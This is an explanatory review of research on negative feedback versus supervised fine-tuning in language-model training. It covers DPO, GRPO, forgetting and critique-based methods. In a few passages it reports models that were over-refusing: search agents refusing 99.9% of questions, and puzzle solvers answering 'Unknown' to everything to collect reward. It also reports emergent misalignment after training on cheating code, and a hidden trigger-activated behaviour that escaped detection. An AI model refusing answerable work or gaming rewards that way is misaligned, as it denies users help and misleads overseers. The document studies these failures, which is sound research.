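Generating "with breadth" requires covering the language instead of keeping to a safe part of it. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) studies the trade-off between hallucination and the loss of variety that this restriction causes. Karbasi and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that generating with breadth is harder than ordinary generation, and sometimes as hard as identification, but that negative examples make it easier. A chatbot that abstains more often faces a similar trade-off, since some of the drop in its false statements comes from answering less.

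### What "in the limit" leaves out

Success "in the limit" means that the detector becomes right after finitely many examples, but the theorem gives no bound on the number, and the detector cannot determine when it has reached that point. The positive result also assumes that every false statement eventually appears with a correct label, so the detector never has to recognise a falsehood it has not already seen. A practical detector has to generalise from a limited number of labels, as Terven and colleagues' selector did with some success on TriviaQA but not well enough on NQ-Open. Karbasi and colleagues list the number of negative examples, labelling errors and computational requirements as open questions.

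The negative result applies to a detector that must succeed in every candidate world and decide whether a model produces any falsehood at all. It could still be feasible to detect most falsehoods in the actual world by using what a model learned in pretraining.

Karbasi and colleagues present the theorems as support for RLHF, but the positive result needs labels that mark statements as true or false, and preference pairs only rank responses. The theorems also don't cover Goldberg's central concern, which is which statements a particular model knows rather than which are true.

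### Unwanted behaviour that spreads

A model may also need negative examples to avoid unwanted behaviour. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as code that cheats, can make it answer unrelated questions unethically, an effect called emergent misalignment. Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, tried to prevent this while still training a model to cheat. A frozen copy of the model checked whether the trained model's answers to other questions were ethical. If one was not, the system generated an ethical alternative and used the two as a preference pair. The total loss was the SFT loss on the cheating task plus 0.1 times the DPO loss on these pairs.

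The model learned to cheat just as well as before, but its alignment score on other questions did not fall. Kolář reports that attempts to steer it using only an SFT loss, with no negative examples, "were not successful". That sentence is the only evidence on the point. The paper gives no scores for those runs and does not describe their data or settings, so they could have failed because the SFT loss was poorly weighted.

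The main experiments are also small, using one model with 4 billion parameters, trained through an adapter, and 24 test questions. A larger model from the same family scored the answers out of 100. Over five runs, the average was 91 with Kolář's method, 90 with representation engineering, which steers a model through its internal activations, and 85 with no protection. Kolář notes that the larger model often gave 85 or 90 to harmless answers that it disagreed with. The six-point gap between his method and no protection is therefore hard to interpret, and the lead over representation engineering is negligible. The method also failed to detect a model with hidden bad behaviour until something triggered that behaviour. These results suggest that preference pairs can limit the spread of a bad habit, but they are weak evidence that SFT cannot do the same.

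### Whether prohibitions are easier to specify than preferences

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) makes a general case for negative feedback. Which of two responses is better depends on who is asking, what they already know, and how accuracy, tone and brevity should be balanced, and no finite set of comparisons can capture all of this. But a fault such as a fabricated citation or instructions for making malware is either present or absent, and a checker can look for each one separately. Each new prohibition rules out some responses and readmits none. Cheng claims that after enough prohibitions, any remaining response is approximately acceptable.

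Cheng's position paper reports no new experiments, and the earlier results it cites give its argument mixed support. Cheng traces sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, to people's preference for responses that agree with them. But people who dislike disagreement may also mark it as a fault. Negative-only training worked well in mathematics but failed on logic puzzles that the models could rarely solve. Cheng also cites KTO, which trains on both desirable and undesirable responses, and Constitutional AI, in which a model uses written principles to revise its own responses, producing examples of what to do.

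Demonstrations can be more compact than prohibitions when a question has one right answer and an unlimited number of wrong ones. If the question is the capital of France, one demonstration of "Paris" shows the model the answer, while ruling out Berlin and Madrid leaves thousands of other places. Prohibitions are efficient here only if the model already favours the right answer among those that remain.

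More seriously, a model can avoid every listed fault and still be useless. "I can't help with that" contains no malware, private data or fabricated citations, and adding more prohibitions of that kind will not exclude it. A developer could prohibit unhelpful responses, but deciding what is unhelpful requires the same knowledge of context that made preferences hard to specify. Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive preferences, and would use prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency. This division is reasonable, but it means giving up the claim that enough prohibitions leave only acceptable responses. Razin and colleagues also found that training on pairs of refusals does not reliably produce more refusals.

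Models have become uselessly cautious in experiments. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained search agents, which look up information before answering. After SFT on data that included refusals, the agents refused only about 10 to 13% of the time. After reinforcement learning from scratch with a reward of 0.05 for refusing, they refused 99.9% of the time. If wrong answers scored 0, refusing was the better choice whenever the chance of success was below 5%, as it may well have been early in training.

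In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train three models on puzzles that asked for the price of a dish, given a chain of comparisons with other dishes. In half of the puzzles, they removed a necessary link, making "Unknown" the right answer. All three models collapsed to answering "Unknown" to every puzzle, including the answerable ones. They had solved almost none of the answerable puzzles before training, so "Unknown" was the easiest way to score. Once every sample in a group gave that answer, the coefficients were all zero and the model had no way to recover.

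SFT on complete solutions did only slightly better, with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solving 7.7% of the answerable puzzles. To fix this, the team added the correct solution to every group in GRPO, much as Yan and colleagues did when every sampled answer failed. The model then solved 39.4% of the answerable puzzles and still recognised 91.9% of the unanswerable ones. A 1.7-billion-parameter model from a newer generation reached 99.3% on both kinds.

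## How much of the gain is due to negative feedback itself

When a model trained with reinforcement learning outperforms one trained with SFT, the penalties for bad responses may not be the reason. Reinforcement learning also trains the model on its own samples, often scores them with a reward model, and may keep the model close to a reference model. Training methods can be sorted into four groups by whether the responses come from the model itself and whether the objective includes a negative term.

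| | No negative term | Negative term |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed responses | SFT on demonstrations or chosen responses | DPO or SimPO on fixed pairs |
| Fresh samples from the model | Online RFT | PPO, GRPO, or DPO on fresh pairs |

Methods in the same row differ in the negative term but not in the source of the responses. Geng and colleagues' comparison of SFT and DPO on the same chosen responses falls within the top row, and Abdulsalam and colleagues' comparison of RFT and GRPO falls within the bottom row. Methods in the same column differ only in the source, as when Shao and colleagues found that Online RFT overtook RFT trained on a fixed set of samples. SFT and GRPO differ in both, so either factor could explain a difference between their results.

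### Varying both factors

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested methods from all four cells. They suspected that the answer depended on how likely good responses were at the start, so they built tasks that let them control this likelihood. In one set, a small model was trained to write shorter responses, and the best responses were very unlikely at first. In another, it was trained to write responses of about 203 tokens, the average length in the data, and it already often wrote responses of that length.

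Negative feedback and fresh samples both helped when the model was unlikely to produce the best responses. On a fixed dataset, DPO shortened responses much more than supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses did. PPO learned faster when it updated on recent samples than on older ones. DPO on fresh pairs ranked by a reward model did better than DPO on fixed pairs, PPO, or supervised training on fresh samples. When the target was the average length, all the methods performed about equally well.

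A simpler test came closer to isolating the effect of the negative term. The model produced sequences of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and the researchers knew the exact reward for each sequence. They compared SFT on the best of several fixed samples with the same training plus a penalty on worse samples. Both versions used the same ranking, but the penalised version did considerably better and nearly matched IPO, a variant of DPO. An update on a pair is usually larger than an SFT update, which could explain faster learning, but it would not explain why IPO earned more reward for a given KL divergence from the starting model when good sequences were unlikely.

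The advantage also appeared with ordinary preference data. DPO received higher scores from reward models than SFT trained on the chosen responses, both with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and with Mistral 7B. DPO lowered the probability of the chosen responses in Pythia but raised it in Mistral. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that this difference arose because Mistral had more capacity and the responses in its preference pairs differed more clearly.

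They explain both factors by arguing that on-policy sampling and negative terms make training "mode-seeking", meaning that it concentrates on good responses that already have high probability under the model. SFT is "mode-covering", because it trains the model towards giving every good response in the data a higher probability. The distinction corresponds to the two directions of the KL divergence. Suppose a model gives two good answers, A and B, probabilities of 0.30 and 0.05, and gives a bad answer 0.65. The target $\pi^*$ gives A and B 0.495 each and the bad answer 0.01. A gradient step of size 1 on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)$, the direction that SFT minimises, favours the rarer good answer, adding 0.20 to A's logit and 0.45 to B's. The same size of step on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, the direction in RLHF's objective, favours the more common one, adding 0.88 to A's logit and 0.24 to B's.

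Negative terms are not always mode-seeking in practice, since training only on failures preserved the variety of solutions in mathematics. Tajwar and colleagues' theorem about negative terms is narrower than their experiments. It shows that a negative term raises the probability of the chosen response faster than SFT does if the log-probability gradients of the chosen and rejected responses point in opposing directions. Rejected responses that are nearly right often violate this condition because they share so much with right answers.

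The bottom row is also limited because the gain from on-policy sampling includes whatever the reward model contributed. In the language experiments, the on-policy methods used a reward model to score fresh samples, while DPO and SFT on fixed data did not.

### Forgetting after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on a new task can damage its other abilities. Lai and colleagues (2025) reported that reinforcement learning causes less of this forgetting than SFT, and credited reinforcement learning's use of negative examples. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (*RL's Razor*, 2025) confirmed the difference but attributed it to on-policy data.

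They trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on chemistry questions with one method from each cell of the table (SFT, SimPO, Online RFT and GRPO) and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, programming and instruction following. Online RFT retained these abilities about as well as GRPO, although it had no negative term. SimPO had a negative term but lost them much as SFT did. The reinforcement-learning runs had no explicit KL penalty keeping the model close to a reference model, so such a penalty cannot explain the result either.

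The similarity between GRPO and Online RFT is mathematically expected, because with fresh samples both move the model in the same average direction on any one prompt. There is therefore little reason to think the negative term changes which solution the model approaches.

The comparison between SFT and SimPO is less conclusive. SimPO's rejected responses came from another model, so the model being trained may already have given them low probability, which is when squeezing is worst. Its chosen responses were the same external demonstrations that SFT used. The experiment therefore shows that adding another model's mistakes to those demonstrations did not prevent forgetting. It does not test fixed demonstrations paired with the model's own mistakes, and it covers only one task.

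Shenfeld and colleagues argue that the important factor is how far the model moves from its original distribution on the new task. On-policy training tends to find a nearby solution because it reweights responses that the model already produces. Suppose a question has two right answers, A and B, which the model gives 30% and 10% of the time, and it answers wrongly the other 60%. Discarding the wrong samples leaves A with 75% and B with 25%. The KL divergence of this distribution from the original is $\log(1/0.4)$, or 0.92, the lowest possible for a distribution that is always right. Perfectly imitating a demonstrator who always writes B would be just as accurate, but the divergence would be $\log(1/0.1)$, or 2.3.

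To test the idea, the team built a small image classifier that could be trained until it stopped improving. They first trained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so many different output distributions were perfectly accurate. The KL divergence on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the classifier forgot about clothing. In the language models, it accounted for 71%. Changes in the weights predicted forgetting much less well.

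The researchers also used the classifier to calculate which perfectly accurate labels were closest to its original outputs. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In a separate check, SFT on data generated by a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between learning and forgetting. SFT can therefore preserve old abilities without a negative term if its demonstrations stay close to what the model would have produced. It is still unknown why a larger divergence on one task damages performance on others.

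These results are compatible with those of Tajwar and colleagues, who measured how well models learned the new task. In their ten-token experiment, methods with a negative term earned more reward but also moved further from the starting model. If divergence causes forgetting, the negative term that helps a model reach unlikely good responses could also make it lose more of its other abilities.

### Learning to judge before learning to answer

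RLHF with a separate reward model often outperforms DPO, although both have a negative term and can learn from the same comparisons. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) examine why in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. Neither passing the comparisons through a reward model nor sampling from the language model can add information to the comparisons.

Their theorems make the difference harder to explain. If the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of rewards, and training finds the exact optimum, then RLHF and direct training on the comparisons produce the same model. This result holds for any number of comparisons, unlike arguments that assume unlimited data. The version with a reference model also requires that the language model can represent the optimal policy.

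Swamy and colleagues propose that the equivalence fails in real training because judging a response is often easier to learn than producing one. A completed Sudoku can be checked with a few simple rules, for example, while solving one may take a long search. Suppose a million policies are possible, but only 1,000 rules for judging answers are plausible, each favouring a different policy. If a comparison can at best rule out half of the remaining candidates, finding the right rule takes at least 10 comparisons, while finding the right policy directly takes at least 20. A developer who learns the rule first can then use reinforcement learning to find the policy it favours, which requires computation but no further comparisons.

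On this account, the gain comes from searching only among policies that are best under some simple rule. Negative feedback is still essential, because a reward model needs rejected responses to learn to tell good responses from bad ones. But the language model need not be trained against those rejected responses, and could instead learn from the samples that the reward model ranks highest, as in RFT.

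To test the account, the team trained Pythia models to summarise text and used DPO on both the fixed and the fresh data, so the choice of algorithm could not explain the difference. They report evidence against explanations based only on closeness to the reference model, on easier optimisation with fresh samples, or on reward models' ability to use a wider range of data. They say the gap between judging and producing is the explanation with the least evidence against it, but acknowledge that they cannot conclusively rule out the others.

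However, developers usually build the reward model from the language model itself, so it is no smaller or simpler in structure. The proposal therefore holds only if training finds a simple judging rule even when the network could represent a complicated one. If the proposal is right, there should also be little advantage on tasks where judging an answer is as hard as producing one.

### What better demonstrations can achieve

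Some comparisons may understate how well SFT can perform because they use poor demonstrations. An earlier study popularised the claim that SFT memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) reproduced SFT's failure to generalise on two similar tasks, then changed only the data.

One task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The other was General Points, in which a player combines the numbers on four cards to make 24. SFT on answers alone worked on puzzles like those in training, but success fell to zero when the Sokoban instructions renamed the moves. The models kept using the old names. When the researchers scored these answers by the old names, a Qwen model succeeded 93% of the time, so it had learned to solve the puzzle but also to ignore the instructions, which never varied in training.

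They addressed this by varying the names of the moves and the values of the face cards across training examples. They also tried adding worked reasoning to the demonstrations. The table gives the Qwen model's success rates in per cent. The reinforcement-learning run began with a short stage of SFT on worked reasoning because the base models rarely received any reward.

| Training | Sokoban, as trained | Moves renamed | Larger grid, two boxes | General Points, as trained | Face cards worth 7 | Five cards |
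|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 | 61 | 25 | 0 |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91 | 84 | 9 | 78 | 70 | 1 |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 100 | 22 | 28 | 95 | 90 | 26 |
| SFT, both changes | 100 | 100 | 40 | 96 | 93 | 29 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 55 | 10 | 93 | 87 | 22 |

Varied prompts mainly helped with new instructions, and worked reasoning mainly helped with harder problems. With both, SFT outperformed reinforcement learning on every result in the table. The results for a Llama model were similar, except that reinforcement learning did better with five cards, at 37% against 23% for SFT.

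SFT's loss had no negative term, but its demonstrations depended on negative feedback. To get the worked reasoning, Lin and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with GRPO on the same task, sampled 16 of its responses to each prompt and discarded the wrong ones. The result shows that SFT can pass on what a model learned through reinforcement learning, much as Shenfeld and colleagues' check did. It does not show that demonstrations alone would have been enough for a model to learn this in the first place.

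The reinforcement-learning baseline may also have been weak. The Llama version solved only 43% of Sokoban puzzles like those in training. The Sokoban reward was given only for moves that matched the expert's, even when a different move also led to a solution. Reinforcement learning with varied prompts might also have done better on the renamed moves.

In some tasks, rejected responses add almost nothing. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. The best accuracy was 89.87% with SFT, 89.46% with DPO alone and 90.05% with nine passes of SFT followed by DPO. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences may be due to chance. Training a small adapter instead of all the weights had a larger effect, reducing SFT's accuracy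 to 87.70%.

The near tie is unsurprising, because the task has only two possible answers. If $z$ is the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, the SFT loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^z}{e^z+1}=-\log\sigma(z)$$

Feng and Yang omit the reference model from their DPO loss, which leaves $-\log\sigma(\beta z)$. Both losses increase $z$ on every example and differ only in how quickly an example's weight shrinks as $z$ grows. When a question has only two possible answers, knowing the right one also tells you the wrong one, so the pair adds no information beyond the correct answer. An open-ended question has many wrong answers, and a rejected response identifies one that needs correcting.

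Developers also have to consider what each kind of data costs. Raghavendra and colleagues ran more than 1,000 training runs on summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics, with budgets of up to 20,000 examples. On every task except instruction following, training on 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT worked about as well as training on 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT. At the prices they paid for mathematics data, the smaller set would cost about $7 to annotate and the larger one about $40.

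The pattern was similar with KTO in place of DPO. Without any SFT, preference training did little for smaller models. Larger models eventually improved at summarisation and instruction following, but only modestly at mathematics. Demonstrations help most when the model needs to adopt a new format, and comparisons help most when it can already produce reasonable responses. But the study compares budgets, so it does not show how much of the benefit of preference pairs comes from the rejected responses rather than the chosen ones.

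### Turning mistakes into questions

A developer may be able to turn useful information from a model's mistake into a demonstration. Zhu and colleagues tried this with vision-language models. They had argued that continued SFT falls behind DPO because it lacks information about the model's mistakes, so they put that information into new SFT examples.

If the model describes a travel book as a recipe book, the method adds two questions to the training data. One asks whether it is a travel book (answer "Yes") and the other whether it is a recipe book (answer "No"). For book covers, the method finds mistakes by comparing the model's output directly with the dataset's annotation. For image captions, GPT-4 receives the correct caption, the model's caption and a list of common visual errors, and writes a corrective conversation.

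The new examples use the ordinary SFT loss but still target the mistake. When a question has only two plausible answers, making "No" more likely makes "Yes" less likely. Any effect on how the model describes images depends on the weights that the two tasks share.

The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 10,000 images from each of three datasets. The table shows the sum of the changes on eight benchmarks relative to the starting model. In the plain DPO runs, the dataset's annotation was the chosen response and the model's own output was the rejected one. SeVa and SIMA are DPO methods that construct their pairs differently.

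| Training | Book covers | Short captions | Longer captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued SFT | +1.1 | +1.0 | +3.7 |
| DPO | +2.3 | +7.9 | +4.8 |
| SeVa | +11.6 | +13.4 | +8.3 |
| SIMA | +8.9 | +9.2 | +13.3 |
| SFT with corrective questions | +14.4 | +16.2 | +18.7 |

SFT with corrective questions had the highest total on every dataset, although SeVa gained more on the comprehension tests after training on short captions (4.8 points against 4.2). The benchmarks use different scales, so the totals are only a rough summary. More than half of each gain came from tests of hallucination (describing things that are not in the image). Training on longer captions with corrective questions reduced the score on a measure of invented objects in captions from 32.0 to 25.4 (lower is better), while continued SFT reduced it to 29.1. The questions therefore improved the model's descriptions as well as its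 answers to similar questions.

The result shows that a method without a negative term can match DPO, but it does not show how much the mistakes themselves contributed. For the captions, GPT-4 also supplied a diagnosis that the plain DPO run lacked, and the corrective questions gave the model more text to learn from. DPO might also have done better with equally precise information, such as a minimally corrected version of the rejected caption. Zhu and colleagues report that preference methods were still more effective at preventing the worst responses. Their method's practical advantage is that it uses less memory, because it keeps only one model loaded, while DPO needs two and PPO up to four.

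### Training on critiques and labels

Written feedback can identify what is wrong with a response, and a model can learn from it through an ordinary SFT loss. In the simplest arrangement, the model receives a prompt and a critique of a first attempt, and learns to produce a corrected response. *Critique fine-tuning*, from 2025, instead gives the model a response and trains it to write the critique. Here the faulty response is part of the input, so training does not teach the model to produce it.

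The results of these methods depend on the quality of the critiques. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of training with written feedback, warns that models may learn to follow every critique, including incorrect ones.

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on all of its responses, good and bad. The method places the feedback before the prompt and trains the model to produce the response that received it. For example, the model might learn to produce a clumsy program after the words "correct but inefficient". After training, a user asks for a response that would receive entirely positive feedback. Training therefore makes a wrong solution more probable after negative feedback without directly making it more probable after praise.

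For a response $y$ and feedback $c$, the optimum of this training follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(y\mid x,c)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,P(c\mid x,y)$$

Suppose the original model is right 30% of the time, and a judge praises 90% of right responses and 20% of wrong ones. Then 27% of all responses are right and praised, and 14% are wrong but praised. A model that has learned this distribution exactly is therefore right about 66% of the time when asked for a response that earns praise. With a perfect judge, it would always be right, and its distribution would match the target of RFT.

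In this ideal case, the bad responses do not affect the model's behaviour after praise, because they only appear after criticism. They can help in practice because the same weights produce both kinds of response. Feedback that mixes praise and criticism may also teach separate qualities that the model can later combine. Responses described as "redundant but correct" and "compact but full of typos" might both score 0.8, which would hide the difference between them. A model that has seen both comments could learn what "correct and compact" means, even if few of its own responses had both qualities.

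Luo and colleagues add a second stage in which the model generates responses to a request for praise, receives new feedback and trains on the results. They report that in pilot experiments the method matched or exceeded RFT and GRPO without filtering responses or converting feedback to scores. This supports the idea that bad responses can be useful as positive training examples in the right context, though pilot experiments are limited evidence that the method would replace established ones.

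Each of these conversions requires something besides a response and the verdict that it is bad.

| Use of negative feedback | Text the model learns to produce | What a bare rejection does not supply |
|---|---|---|
| RFT | A response that passed | A successful sample for the same prompt |
| Corrective questions | Answers about the mistake | The correct content and the location of the error |
| Correction after a critique | A revised response | A sound critique and a better response |
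| Critique fine-tuning | A critique | An explanation of what is wrong |
| Responses conditioned on feedback | Any response, after its feedback | Good responses from which to learn what praise means |

The last method needs the least information in each example, since the feedback could be just the word "bad". But if a dataset contained only rejected responses, the model would have no examples of what should follow "good". A negative term can use such a dataset directly, but which responses become more likely instead then depends on what the model already knows.
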